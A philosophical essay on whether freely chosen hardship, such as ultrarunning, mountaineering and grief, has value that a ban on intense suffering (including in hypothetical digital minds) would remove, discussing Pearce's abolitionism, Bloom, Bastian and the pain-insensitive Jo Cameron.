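# Whether Chosen Hardship Has a Value That a Ban on Suffering Would Destroy

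## What suffering is, and what the dispute is about

People sometimes choose pain, fear, hunger or exhaustion, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether the unpleasantness itself has any value or is only something they put up with to get something else. Long-distance running is a clear example. In March 2024 Jasmin Paris, an Edinburgh veterinarian and research scientist, became the first woman to finish the Barkley Marathons, a race of five loops through a Tennessee forest. Runners have 60 hours to find their way by map and compass, mostly off the trails, and Paris finished with 99 seconds left. According to iRunFar's *2026 Barkley Marathons Results* (2026), only 20 people have finished in the race's 40 years, about 2% of participants. Nobody finished in 2025 or 2026, and Paris is still the only woman who has ever finished.

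It was her third attempt, so she knew what the race involved. In iRunFar's *Self-Confidence* (2024), an interview from the week after the race, she listed what runners there can expect: feeling sick, falling asleep on their feet, getting scratched by briars, feeling lonely, and wondering why they came. Before the last loop she could hardly stand, and she threw up the rice pudding she had forced down. The final kilometre was so painful that she still shuddered to think of it. She said her main motive was an "intrinsic desire" to see whether she could do it. In Orato World Media's *First woman conquers the mysterious Barkley Marathon* (2024), she recalled enjoying the first two laps, including the butterflies, despite a hurt ankle. At the finish she felt relief first, and happiness only once she had her breath back.

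Suppose a pill had taken away the nausea and pain of that last kilometre but left everything else the same, including the hills, the navigation, the deadline and the real chance of failing. Would she have lost anything worth having? Abolitionists such as the philosopher David Pearce, who want to use technology to end all suffering, would say no. Many climbers, pilgrims and mourners would say yes, at least about their own suffering.

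### Suffering, pain, effort and difficulty

Suffering is a bodily or emotional experience that is markedly unpleasant to the one who has it, such as food poisoning or humiliation. Intense suffering is suffering severe enough to fall under the kind of ban discussed below, though people who agree that there should be a threshold may disagree about where it should be.

Pain is a narrower notion than suffering. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain for the first time since 1979. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the task force, explains the reasoning. IASP now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles the experience such damage brings. A note to the definition distinguishes pain from nociception,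 the response of sensory nerves to harm, since nerve activity does not by itself establish that anyone is in pain. Because resemblance is enough, the definition leaves room for pain in a mind that has no tissue to damage. Suffering includes shame and grief, which are not pain in this sense, and some pain, such as that of a stubbed toe, hardly amounts to suffering.

Effort is the exertion of body or mind towards a goal, and it may or may not feel bad. Difficulty is how much effort or skill an activity demands of the person doing it, so the same rock face can be difficult for a novice and easy for a guide. A person can face difficulty while making almost no effort, for example by giving up on a hard puzzle after one clue.

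Effort and difficulty can occur without suffering, and suffering can occur without them. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *When is suffering good?* (2021), the psychologist Paul Bloom described doing the New York Times crosswords, which get harder from Monday to Saturday. Monday's bores him, so he tries Friday's or Saturday's, often fails to finish, and enjoys it because he is "a little bit of a long shot". A toothache, by contrast, takes no effort but can ruin a night. Bloom's *The Sweet Spot* also draws on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's work on flow, an absorption in a task so complete that people lose track of time and forget to eat. Flow needs a task hard enough to prevent boredom but not so hard that it causes anxiety. A rule against intense suffering would still allow hard crosswords and flow, which matters because much of what people say in praise of suffering is,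 on inspection, praise of effort or difficulty.

### Current accounts of suffering

In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?* (2025), the psychiatrist Brent Kious distinguishes three uses of the word "suffering". It can mean unpleasant sensations such as pain, nausea and itches. It can mean a failure to flourish, whether or not the person feels it. It can also mean distress at a threat to something the person values.

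Michael Brady (2025), in *Why we should be experientialists about suffering*, argues that suffering is necessarily an experience. He defines it as an unpleasant feeling together with a desire, at that moment, that the feeling not be occurring. He is answering philosophers such as Jennifer Corns, who holds that people suffer when and only when something significantly disrupts their agency, meaning their capacity to function and act in their various roles. On her view, someone whose injury ends their running suffers even when they feel nothing bad about it. *Objective suffering* (2025) points out that such a view might let researchers study suffering as directly as they study a broken bone. Ordinary speech does not settle the dispute, since people are said to "suffer" financial losses they have not yet noticed, but shorelines are also said to "suffer" erosion. Brady's main reply is that grief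 is plainly suffering and yet is part of functioning well after a death, so suffering cannot simply be a breakdown of function. This reply relies on his further view that some suffering is virtuous.

Brady's second condition oddly implies that an endurance athlete who doesn't want her pain to stop isn't suffering. Paris told Orato World Media that she became indifferent to her own pain when she was alone in the dark and unable to eat. If she really had no wish for it to stop, then by Brady's definition she wasn't suffering during that time. A definition that requires only a markedly unpleasant experience would say she was. Anyone drafting a ban would have to choose between these definitions. Nelson (2025), in *Suffering and Intellectual (Dis)Ability*, instead distinguishes suffering from a merely bad feeling by the ability to make meaning of it.

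Kious takes up the value-based use, which he traces to the physician Eric Cassell, and argues that suffering in this sense matters very little morally beyond the losses that cause it. In one of his cases, two men arrive at a hospital with identical heart attacks, and there is only one treatment room. One man is terrified, and the other, after years of meditation, is calm. Kious thinks the doctor should flip a coin, because the terror adds nothing to the claim to treatment that the heart attack gives each man. He reaches the same conclusion about two children facing a dog, two students with equally poor papers, and two employees, one of whom must be let go. From these cases he draws what he calls the indicator theory, which holds that distress mainly signals which other things matter, and that weighing it alongside the loss it signals counts the loss twice. He still gives distress some weight,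 though he thinks almost any other human good outweighs it. In his view, a man who secretly used a device to fill a passer-by with terror would be doing wrong even if nothing else came of it.

If Kious is right, a rule that removed distress and left people's losses in place would achieve much less than its supporters hope. But his cases mostly involve brief or moderate distress. He allows that a patient facing severe lifelong anxiety may have the stronger claim to help, though he attributes this mostly to the damage anxiety does to the rest of a life, and admits that severe anxiety without such damage is hard to imagine. He also largely sets aside bodily pain. His argument therefore mostly leaves out the worst experiences, which are the ones a ban would target. His cases also concern whom to help, so we can learn little from them about whether someone may choose distress for herself.

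### Kinds of value

Something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. An evening with an old friend is a plausible example. Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. A visit to the dentist has this kind of value, and people would skip it if a mouthwash did the same job.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a common thought experiment for finding out which is which. The machine would give a person the experience of a perfect life, including its accomplishments, while their body lay on a table. In *Can we live a good life without suffering?*, Bloom told Sean Illing that he would refuse to be plugged in because he wants to do things and look after people, and the machine would give him only the impression of doing so. If he is right, part of the value of Paris's finish is that she actually ran the course, and no feeling, pleasant or painful,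 could replace that.

An organic unity is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have alone. For example, a discord is ugly by itself, but a song may be better with it. Defenders of ordeals can use this idea to resist the abolitionist's conclusion while accepting the premise that pain on its own is always bad. They can hold that a climb as a whole is better for containing some pain.

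Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. In an introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. When they imagine empty space, they see nothing missing. On this view, a life can be more or less flawed, and the best it can be is flawless. They note that this view is controversial and that suffering-focused ethics does not depend on it. But someone who holds it has to explain the worth of a hard climb entirely by the troubles it prevents or relieves.

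### Chosen and unchosen suffering

Bloom defends only chosen suffering. In IAI's *The pleasure of suffering*, an interview about his book, his examples include hot baths, frightening films, sadomasochism, marathon training and having children. He says most suffering is awful and there is little to be said for the unchosen kind. Drawing on C. S. Lewis, he says that fasting can show control and mastery, while there is not much good in going hungry for lack of food, even though the stomach may feel the same in both cases.

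Hardship can count as chosen even if nobody sought it. A widow did not choose her husband's death, but if she turns down a drug that would lift her grief, she has chosen to keep grieving. The choice requires competence and a rough idea of what the experience will be like. Paris had that idea by her third attempt, but a first-time entrant has less of one. Some choices barely count as choices. When the interviewer for IAI asked whether praise of suffering might suit employers who overwork their staff, Bloom classed overwork as unchosen, although many overworked people had signed a contract and needed to pay rent.

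Most research on trauma concerns unchosen suffering. Kious cites studies that link traumatic experiences to later depression, substance abuse and suicide. Some survivors report that they grew through what happened to them, though Bloom is sceptical about such growth. These findings don't settle the value of chosen ordeals. An assault victim did not agree to the assault and could not stop it, whereas a Barkley runner can drop out at any point. If helplessness causes part of the harm, studies of victims will overstate the harm that an equally painful ordeal does to a volunteer. Runners also select themselves, so they may differ from victims in resilience to begin with. Growth after trauma, where it occurs, would show at most that suffering can have instrumental value by leading to something good. Chosen ordeals can still cause trauma, as when a climber sees a partner fall.

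Some of Bloom's own evidence needs the same sorting. He lists five facts that link suffering with meaning:

- People who call their lives meaningful report more anxiety and struggle than people who call their lives happy.
- The countries whose citizens report the most meaning tend to be poor.
- The jobs that people find most meaningful, such as medicine and the clergy, often involve other people's pain.
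- People asked for their most meaningful experiences tend to recall extremes, painful ones among them.
- People often choose pursuits that they know will test them.

Most citizens of poor countries did not choose poverty, and the pain that a doctor deals with is the patient's. Only the last item is directly about chosen hardship, and Bloom thinks it is the most important. It shows what people seek out and believe to matter, but it does not separate the unpleasant feeling from the effort, risk and goal that come with it.

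### What an absolute ban would forbid

A digital person is a conscious mind with a person's capacities that runs on a computer, whether copied from a human brain or newly created. Whether such minds are possible is an open question, but some writers already propose limits on digital suffering. An absolute ban would be a permanent rule against intense suffering in digital minds, with no exception for consent. Under this ban, a digital Jasmin Paris could run a simulation of the Barkley Marathons and get lost, tire, fall behind and fail. But if the last kilometre caused intense suffering, she could not have that experience, even if she understood it well and asked for it repeatedly.

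### Three claims that people run together

Defenders of chosen hardship may be claiming that suffering is good in itself, that it is needed for other good things, or that people are entitled to choose it. Each claim needs different support.

Few people hold the first claim in a general form. Brady comes nearest in *Suffering as Experiential*, where he holds that suffering can have intrinsic as well as instrumental value, but he means particular forms of it and agrees that suffering often damages happiness. People's accounts of their own ordeals give the claim little support. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, informally asked a handful of people why they enjoy sadomasochism. Some said that, despite appearances, they did not suffer at all. Others suffered but found that the intensity or the power dynamics more than made up for it, and a third group wanted the altered state of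 mind that the pain produced. None of them clearly enjoyed the suffering itself, which suggests that the appeal lies in what comes with the pain. But the sample is tiny, and enjoying something is different from its being good.

Greenberg and Bloom disagreed on the second claim. Greenberg suggested that something else could often provide the same benefit as suffering. Three days of a miserable cold make a person grateful for health, but a gratitude exercise might do so too. Bloom answered that some pleasures need contrast. One has to feel the heat of the sauna to get the shock of the cold lake, and a revenge film would be worse without the killing that sets it off. He added that if there were a painless substitute, people would have found it by now. That is a fair point about people with human brains, but it is much weaker for a digital person, whose designers might alter the link between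 contrast and pleasure directly.

The dispute also depends on how much suffering the other goods need. Bloom told IAI that a meaningful pursuit intrinsically involves effort, struggle or concern, and that an awareness of risk, with the anxiety it brings, can sometimes be enough. He doubts that more suffering means more meaning and thinks a threshold is more likely. By "meaning" he has in mind what people ordinarily regard as meaningful, so his claim is partly about common opinion. If the threshold lies below intense suffering, the second claim could be true and a ban on intense suffering would still not take away any meaning.

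The third claim can be true even if the other two are false. A competent adult is entitled to do many things that do her no good, such as entering a pointless race. Knutsson and Vinding hold that the victim's own judgement is part of what makes severe suffering so serious. They describe victims who reject their suffering and victims who never accepted it, perhaps because they cannot form such a judgement. A runner who knows the course, expects the pain and judges it worth bearing belongs in neither group. Her entitlement to run may not outweigh every reason for a ban. But even if an abolitionist shows that her suffering was bad for her and that she could have had the same goods without it, the abolitionist still has to show that anyone may stop her.

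## The proposal to abolish suffering, and people who hardly suffer

The best-known proposal to abolish suffering comes from David Pearce, who wants to change the nervous system so that races, work and love affairs continue but nothing ever feels bad. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he believes that preventing suffering always comes before creating pleasure. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that biotechnology would end suffering in all sentient life over the next thousand years or so, and that the world's last unpleasant experience would be "a precisely dateable event". By 2020 he had shortened his estimate to a few centuries.

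### What Pearce would change

In his essay collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) starts from the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people's mood to drift back to a personal baseline after good or bad events. He argues that lottery winners and newlyweds don't stay elated because feedback mechanisms in the brain dampen lasting pleasure, so wealth and better institutions can't make people much happier for long. He cites twin studies which suggest that the baseline is partly heritable, and therefore thinks interventions should target genes.

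The 1995 plan targets the mesolimbic dopamine system, a pathway from the midbrain to the brain's emotional and frontal regions that drives motivation and much of the feeling of reward. Pearce says it originates in only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons. He wants to add more of them and reduce their inhibition. Because too much dopamine activity can trigger psychosis, he would also boost serotonin, which he links to patience and empathy. Other changes would remove chemical triggers of pain such as bradykinin and substance P. Later generations would inherit all these changes. People already alive would take slow-acting drugs, because he thinks a delay between dose and reward prevents bingeing. As evidence that a lasting improvement in mood is possible, he cites tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s who became exceptionally happy after a few weeks on iproniazid, though most of them had not been depressed.

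Pearce wants people to go on being happy about things, rather than feel undirected bliss. A rat with an electrode in its reward system will press a lever for days and neglect food and sleep. To avoid this, Pearce would also rewire the links between the reward system and the cortex, so that people could take pleasure in whatever, on reflection, they want to care about.

Pearce admits that some of his neuroscience is "simplistic to the point of parody", and he has since revised parts of it. In a later exchange with TheMadFool on an online philosophy forum, he placed the source of pure pleasure in a cubic millimetre of the rat's ventral pallidum and said that nobody yet knew its molecular basis. Such corrections don't undermine the proposal as long as pleasure has some mechanism that engineers can adjust. The proposal depends much more on whether a mind can do without bad feelings.

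### Moods that never fall below +70

Pearce argues that feelings guide an animal by changing with its circumstances, and that these changes can guide it at any level of well-being. He calls them "information-sensitive gradients" of well-being. In his illustration, human moods run from −10 to +10 and those of a future civilisation from +70 to +100. He says this is not a prediction, and he chose a wide range to answer critics who expect a life of bliss to be monotonous.

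A hypothetical woman called Maya lives on the upper scale. She is at +90 while reading in a warm room, and drops to +75 when the heating fails. She still feels better than any human alive today, but she prefers +90, so she fixes the boiler. When a friend stops returning her calls, her mood falls from +95 to +80, and she tries to find out what she did wrong. She learns from both events without feeling bad.

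Some arithmetic shows why this could work. If every human mood score x, from −10 to +10, becomes 85 + 1.5x, the worst mood scores +70, a neutral one +85 and the best +100. Every experience keeps its rank, and the gaps between experiences stay in proportion. Someone who chose only by comparing such scores would act the same way on either scale, even under risk. For example, a coin toss between −10 and +10 averages 0, which is worse than a certain +2. On the new scale, the toss averages 85 and the certain option gives 88.

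The match no longer holds when one option is to feel nothing, because unconsciousness is 0 on both scales. A person at −8 may beg for an anaesthetic, but Maya never would, since her worst moments are far better than feeling nothing. She would also lose more by dying, which fits Pearce's claim that exuberantly happy people have a fierce will to survive.

The arithmetic also assumes that crossing from pleasure into pain makes no special difference to how people act. Pain seizes attention in a way that a smaller pleasure may not, and Maya might let the boiler wait if +75 is already ecstasy. For bodily injury, Pearce suggests connecting the nerves that signal damage to cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours, or fitting prostheses that automatically pull a hand off a hot stove. He points out that robots already avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything. But nobody has yet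 built a mind that could settle whether people need unpleasant feelings, and Pearce concedes that certain acts of judgement or self-examination might require them, in which case abolition would appeal to fewer people.

If Pearce is right, Jasmin Paris could have run her last kilometre at +72 and touched the finish at +98. He had brains in mind when he made the proposal, and he doubts that conventional computers could ever be conscious in any interesting way. He would therefore doubt that digital persons could exist on such machines, but if they could, their designers would face the same question about the zero point.

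### Meaning, struggle and art

Critics worry that a life without suffering would lack meaning. Pearce replies that life would have more meaning, because people would feel a stronger sense of significance throughout their lives than anyone does today. This reply is weak, because a person could be engineered to feel that stacking coins was profoundly significant. Bloom's objection to the experience machine, that it gives only the impression of doing things, applies here too.

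Pearce has a better argument from childbirth. Many mothers in history found meaning in the agony of labour, yet few people now think that anaesthesia takes away a birth's meaning. The child, the bond and the danger remain when the pain goes. But women have rarely gone through labour to test themselves, whereas people enter the Barkley because it is hard. The comparison shows that meaning can survive the loss of pain, at least when people were not seeking the pain.

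On personal growth, Pearce replies that suffering coarsens people at least as often as it improves them. He imagines someone who lost both legs in an accident and now says that this made them a great artist. He thinks they would have refused the same bargain beforehand, 20 years of suffering in return for boundless self-development, and he takes their later gratitude to be a comforting rationalisation. But refusing the bargain shows only that it demands too much suffering, and Paris accepted a much smaller hardship three times.

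Another member of the forum described to Pearce a real case in which mental illness and a mother's death had been devastating but had also turned a self-centred hedonist into someone with more empathy. The member added that this belief might be self-deception, like a hostage's love for a captor. Pearce answered that people need such rationalisations to cope, and that it would be catastrophic to conclude from them that future generations should suffer too. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to preserve suffering as a matter of policy, but it doesn't show that the member was wrong about the empathy. To show that, Pearce needs his further claim that empathy has other sources, such as the love and trust that people briefly feel on the drug MDMA.

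Pearce replies that happier people might create more art, since bursts of creative energy often look like mild euphoria. They could also amplify their appreciation of art until our present enjoyment of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* seemed a "distracting tickle" by comparison. When a journalist interviewing him for FARSIGHT's *The Painless Future* asked whether people who had never suffered would find Shakespeare's tragedies incomprehensible, Pearce talked about AI art, some of which he considers more beautiful than anything in the Louvre.

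In 1995 Pearce accepted that our happy descendants might be unable to conceive of unhappiness. He compared them to people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind through brain damage and don't know it. Such descendants might love the sound of *King Lear* without grasping what happens to Lear when his daughter dies. They would have lost some understanding even if they enjoyed the play as much as we do.

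Friendship raises a similar problem. Pearce says that a happy person with enhanced motivation would work harder to help a friend after a terrible accident than anyone can now. He told FARSIGHT that he would want his death to reduce his friends' well-being, but not to make them suffer. On Maya's scale, his friends might fall from +95 to +70 and still long for him. Whether that would count as mourning depends on whether grief has to hurt.

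Pearce suspects that many of these objections come from attachment to the way things are. He imagines that we meet an alien civilisation that ended suffering and now lives on gradients of bliss. He thinks the aliens would find us psychotic if we urged them to bring back their ancestral horrors. This is a persuasive argument against bringing back horrors, and against imposing suffering on people who have escaped it. But suppose one of the aliens asks to feel real exhaustion and fear, once, on a mountain. We could refuse to impose suffering on the others and still think it wrong to stop her.

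### *Brave New World* and the right to be unhappy

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) contains a famous protest against a painless society. Its World State conditions citizens from before birth and gives them soma, a drug that takes away distress. John, whom the others call the Savage, grew up outside it and reads Shakespeare. The Controller, Mustapha Mond, tells him that the new world cannot produce tragedies because it is stable and its people are content. John says he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy". John agrees, and also claims the old age, disease, hunger and torture that Mond adds to the list.

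Pearce thinks soma misrepresents his proposal. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* points out that Huxley's citizens still have unpleasant feelings, and take soma when they do. The drug also makes them docile, while Pearce wants to increase drive. He argues that happier people should be harder to exploit, because low mood goes with submission and mood-lifting drugs can make animals rise in rank and reject a subordinate role. He may be right, but a government that could set its citizens' moods would gain a new means of control.

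Pearce says that nobody is likely to be forced to be happy, and he asks what right traditionalists would have to make others suffer. But he also writes that deliberately re-creating today's ordinary states of mind "may be outlawed as cruel and immoral", and that there would be no going back after the transition. Children born with altered genes would not have chosen the change. Pearce therefore describes a voluntary programme but also the beginnings of an absolute ban, and the Savage's protest is an argument mainly against the ban.

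John weakens his case by accepting Mond's whole list, because someone can defend the right to climb a dangerous mountain without defending cancer. Huxley may not have meant him as a hero. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, argues that the novel treats those who resist utopia with heavy irony, and that Huxley thought most of the World State's measures, including eugenics, would be necessary in some form. John retreats to a lighthouse, where he lives alone, whips himself and eventually hangs himself.

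### Does pleasure need pain?

In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020), Brock Bastian, a psychologist who has also run laboratory studies of shared pain, agrees with Pearce on the title's question, answering "of course". But he doubts that abolishing suffering is possible, or that the results would be as good as Pearce hopes. He thinks Pearce misunderstands how pleasure works. His argument is about human psychology, whereas Nietzsche praised suffering for building character and strength.

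Bastian's main claim in *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018) is that pleasure is relative. Bloom said this of some pleasures, such as the cold lake after the sauna. Bastian extends it from hot spas and cold pools to pleasure in general. He adds that people get used to things, so a permanent stay in a luxury resort would soon stop being a treat. He also asks how anyone would know that a very high mood was high if it became normal.

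Pearce replies that lifelong depressives suffer horribly without having known happiness, so a person should not need to have known misery to be happy. But pleasure might depend on contrast even if pain does not. Pearce's stronger point is that a drop in well-being from +100 to +75 is itself a contrast, and engineers could make it as steep as they liked. He also wants to alter the mechanism of adaptation that Bastian's argument relies on.

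Bastian answers that someone used to +100 might find low levels of bliss quite uncomfortable. If so, the engineers would have recreated suffering at a higher point on the scale. But something can be worse than usual without feeling bad. A good meal the day after a superb one is slightly disappointing, but people still enjoy it. Bastian would have to show that a mind can't register something as worse without also registering it as bad, and his examples from spas and holidays don't show that. They also don't require intense suffering, since a cold pool is enough.

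He also argues that numbing pain numbs pleasure. In two experiments he describes, researchers at Ohio State University gave 167 students either 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo, waited an hour, and showed them 40 pictures ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Students on the painkiller rated both the good and the bad pictures as less extreme. In the experiment where students also rated how much blue the pictures contained, the painkiller did not change those ratings. This suggests that pleasure and pain depend partly on the same processes in ordinary brains, but it is little evidence about a brain redesigned for more pleasure and less pain.

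Bastian's worry about achievement is harder to answer. He asks how anyone could have a sense of accomplishment in a world "where nothing was hard and everything was easy". Tasks could still be hard in the world Pearce proposes, since a task can be hard for Maya even if trying and failing never feel terrible. But if part of the accomplishment lies in carrying on when you badly want to stop, Maya can't have that part.

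### Would these views condemn a cold swim?

Suppose a woman swims in a cold lake every morning and finds the first minute unpleasant. A strict negative utilitarian would call that minute a small evil and say she should replace it with a painless swim if that would do her as much good. But Pearce says in the debate that the question is whether to abolish the biology of "involuntary suffering", so he does not object to her swim, though he would expect her descendants to lose interest in the cold.

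Magnus Vinding, who edited Pearce's essays, gives priority to extreme suffering. He notes that we would rush an ambulance to a person in agony, but would feel no urgency about giving happy people pills that made them even happier. He sees little moral weight in the difference between dreamless sleep and ecstasy, but immense weight in the difference between sleep and torture. A minute's swim in cold water is far from extreme suffering, so Vinding could object to it only if it somehow took help away from people in agony.

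The writer Teo Ajantaival argues that if only suffering matters for its own sake, other goods keep most of their importance because they help reduce suffering. Friendship wards off loneliness, for example, and knowledge helps prevent disease. On this view, the swim may be well worth a minute of unpleasantness if it leaves the woman calmer and better able to care for a sick father. A swim that did nothing except hurt would be slightly bad, but a rule against it might cause more distress than the water does.

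So none of these views has to condemn a mild hardship that someone freely chooses, but severe ones are harder to reconcile with them. If Paris's last kilometre was extreme suffering, Vinding's priority might seem to apply to it, though his and Knutsson's account of severe suffering puts great weight on the victim's rejection of it. Ajantaival would have to ask whether Paris's run prevented more suffering than it caused, which Paris herself probably never considered.

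### Jo Cameron

Pearce likes to cite Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher who seems to live near the top of the scale. He told FARSIGHT that she worked with disabled children. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she had a small bone removed from the base of her thumb, an operation that normally hurts a good deal afterwards. She had a general anaesthetic and a nerve block, contrary to FARSIGHT's account that she declined anaesthesia. Her doctors were surprised that after the block wore off she still rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took nothing stronger than paracetamol.

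She turned out to have a lifetime of painless injuries, including a broken wrist and many cuts and burns. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh burning. A year before the thumb operation, surgeons had replaced a hip so badly worn that it should have been very painful, but she had felt nothing. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". FARSIGHT quotes her describing childbirth as "quite enjoyable, really".

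At 70 she also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She reported never panicking, even in a recent car accident, and the clinicians found her talkative, happy and optimistic. She has long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence and forgetting where she put her keys.

Habib and colleagues traced her condition to a combination of two genetic changes. One is a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other change is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters near that gene, in a region the team named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects. Her son, who inherited the deletion but not the variant, is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and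 feel pain normally.

*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) explains how the missing stretch of DNA has its effect. When the researchers cut it from one of the two copies in human kidney cells, FAAH activity fell by about half. The stretch contains a switch that boosts FAAH, and it also helps keep chemical tags from shutting the gene down. In skin cells from Cameron, 797 other genes were at least twice as active as in cells from four healthy women, and 348 were less than half as active. One of the more active genes makes BDNF, a protein with antidepressant effects. With so many differences, nobody can yet say which ones make her cheerful. Companies have tried to imitate part of her condition with drugs that block the FAAH enzyme, but by 2023 none had come into medical use, and one had killed a trial participant, apparently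 through effects on other targets.

Cameron's case is a problem for Bastian's claim that less pain means less pleasure. She feels almost no pain and seems to enjoy life, though nobody has measured how intense her pleasures are. Her case is also a problem for Pearce, because her pleasures gave her no usable warning when her hip wore out and her skin burned. Pearce would say, correctly, that she lacks the engineered gradients he has in mind, but that also means her case doesn't test them.

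Her case offers the least evidence about love, loss and purpose. The clinicians noted that she had remarried and had two children, and that her father had died, but not how she took his death or what she lives for. The questionnaires don't help here because they cover worry and low mood over the previous two weeks. Her years of teaching suggest that a person can have a serious purpose without much anxiety, but they don't show whether she has mourned anyone or what that was like for her.

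### People who feel no pain, and what single cases can show

FARSIGHT groups Cameron with people who have congenital insensitivity to pain and describes them all as free of fear and anxiety, but their conditions differ. In a better-known form of congenital insensitivity, people lack a working version of SCN9A, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves need to fire. They feel no bodily pain but can be as frightened, lonely or ashamed as anyone else, whereas Cameron has very little bodily pain or emotional suffering. Congenital insensitivity is dangerous, especially for children, who may bite through their tongues or walk on broken bones because nothing hurts.

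Pearce also points to hyperthymic people, who are exceptionally cheerful without being manic. The futurist Anders Sandberg says he has a "ridiculously high hedonic set-point". Such cases suggest that people can have a high average mood and still work productively. But these people still have bad moments, so their cases don't show that anyone could do without such moments.

Cameron's case shows that a person can hold down a job, raise children and reach old age with almost no pain or anxiety, but it doesn't show how most people with her genes would fare. Habib and colleagues think that there are probably others like her, and some of them may have died young of injuries they never felt. Cameron can't say what she is missing, because she has never had an ordinary sensitivity to pain. Nobody has lived both forms of life, so Pearce's confident claim that anyone who tried both would choose the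 one he proposes is untested.

People who choose hardship are in a better position to judge, since most of them have also known comfort and sought something else. A climber who feels no physical pain because she lacks a working SCN9A gene could still be terrified and exhausted, and it isn't obvious that her climb would be worth less than anyone else's. If she were also spared the terror and the misery of exhaustion, the answer would be less clear. For climbers, initiates, people who fast, mourners and artists, the question is whether the good in what they do would remain if the suffering were removed and everything else stayed the same.

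## Mountaineering and the value of difficulty

Climbers who write about high mountains rarely describe having a good time there. In *Because It Is There* (1999), the economist George Loewenstein presented this as a problem for utility theory, the standard economic model in which people pick whatever option they value most. In practice, economists often assume that people value things they can consume, such as food, warmth and entertainment, and a high mountain provides very little of these.

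Bloom retells Loewenstein's evidence in The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated*. The diaries and journals of serious mountaineers described what seemed to be "unrelenting misery from end to end", with cold in which people could lose fingers and toes, exhaustion, snow-blindness, altitude sickness, sleeplessness, constant hunger and fear. Climbers were also bored, because they spent most of an ascent on monotonous activities such as lying for hours in a small, smelly tent until the weather cleared.

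A hedonist could still say that the pleasure comes afterwards. *A Plea for Risk* (Ebert and Robertson, 2013) quotes the extreme skier Eric Pehota, who says that after two or three weeks of soup and ice, a burger is the best he has ever had and even warm beer tastes good. This is the contrast Bastian describes. But a long, wet walk would make the burger taste nearly as good, without the risk of frostbite.

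A better reply is that climbers may misremember what an expedition was like. Neal Cole explains in *What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations* (2013) that some climbers recognised that their memory of an expedition could change almost as soon as they reached the top. People tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its ending, with little regard for its length, so a good last day can improve the memory of a dreadful month. Loewenstein also described an "empathy gap", in which people who are warm and fed can't properly imagine being cold and starving. Several climbers complained that they could not convey the experience, even in writing. If memory and imagination are this limited, a veteran may choose her next expedition with a poorer idea of what awaits her than her experience suggests. But climbers who knew that their memories were unreliable mostly kept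 climbing, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

Companionship doesn't explain much either. Older mountaineering books praised it, but Loewenstein found that recent ones were more likely to describe loneliness, and sometimes friends who had become enemies by the end of the climb. He thought modern climbers were more honest.

### Loewenstein's four motives

Loewenstein attributed mountaineering mostly to four other motives: self-signalling, goal completion, mastery and meaning. He also thought climbers cared about fame more than they liked to admit, and that some attached a scientific or humanitarian aim to an expedition to hide this.

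Self-signalling means doing something partly to prove to oneself that one has a quality one would like to have. Climbing a difficult mountain suits this purpose because it is hard to fake, whereas someone who joins a gym and rarely goes can't take much comfort from her membership. What a climber proves depends on what she had to overcome. A hard stretch of rock can show her whether she is skilful even if it causes her no pain, but she has to be miserable to find out whether she can bear misery.

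Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, distinguish active self-control, such as putting up with pain for a distant and uncertain gain, from passive self-control, such as turning down a chocolate dessert. Refusing a dessert hardly hurts, so a person could prove a good deal about her willpower without suffering, but she could not prove that she can bear agony. That would be a real loss, though this knowledge is most useful to people who expect to face agony again, and nobody would in the world Pearce proposes.

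Goal completion is the drive to finish what one has started. Loewenstein suspected that it is innate, and that people set goals partly to resist their own preference for immediate comfort. Cole mentions a neighbour who always has a project under way and lets nobody distract her from it, though her projects presumably don't involve the physical suffering that mountaineering does. The motive requires a goal and some obstacles, but not suffering.

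Some climbers die because of "summit fever", which drives them on past their agreed turnaround time even when they know that this could be fatal. John van Giel argues in *Why turning back can be hard, hurting and treacherous* (2026) that the best mountaineers are those who know when to stop. A climber who felt no cold or exhaustion would have fewer reasons to stop, so on a real mountain some discomfort may keep a determined climber from going too far.

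Mastery is the pleasure of being good at something and in control of one's surroundings. It tends to reduce suffering, because a sense of control makes pain easier to tolerate and people less afraid. Climbers seem calm about dangers they can influence and more afraid of those they can't, such as falling rocks. An expert will therefore usually suffer less than a novice on the same steep ridge. But mastery does need difficulty, because people aren't proud of mastering something easy.

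In his discussion of meaning, Loewenstein wrote that climbers who had nearly died almost always wanted to give more time and energy to the people close to them, and less to careers and possessions. He thought the experience made them aware of their own mortality and stopped them from putting things off. Some fear may be necessary for this change. A climber who learned that a rock had missed her by a metre, but felt no dread, might go back to the office unchanged. But the dread can be brief, and the weeks of cold and hunger don't seem to contribute, since other people reach the same resolution at a friend's funeral.

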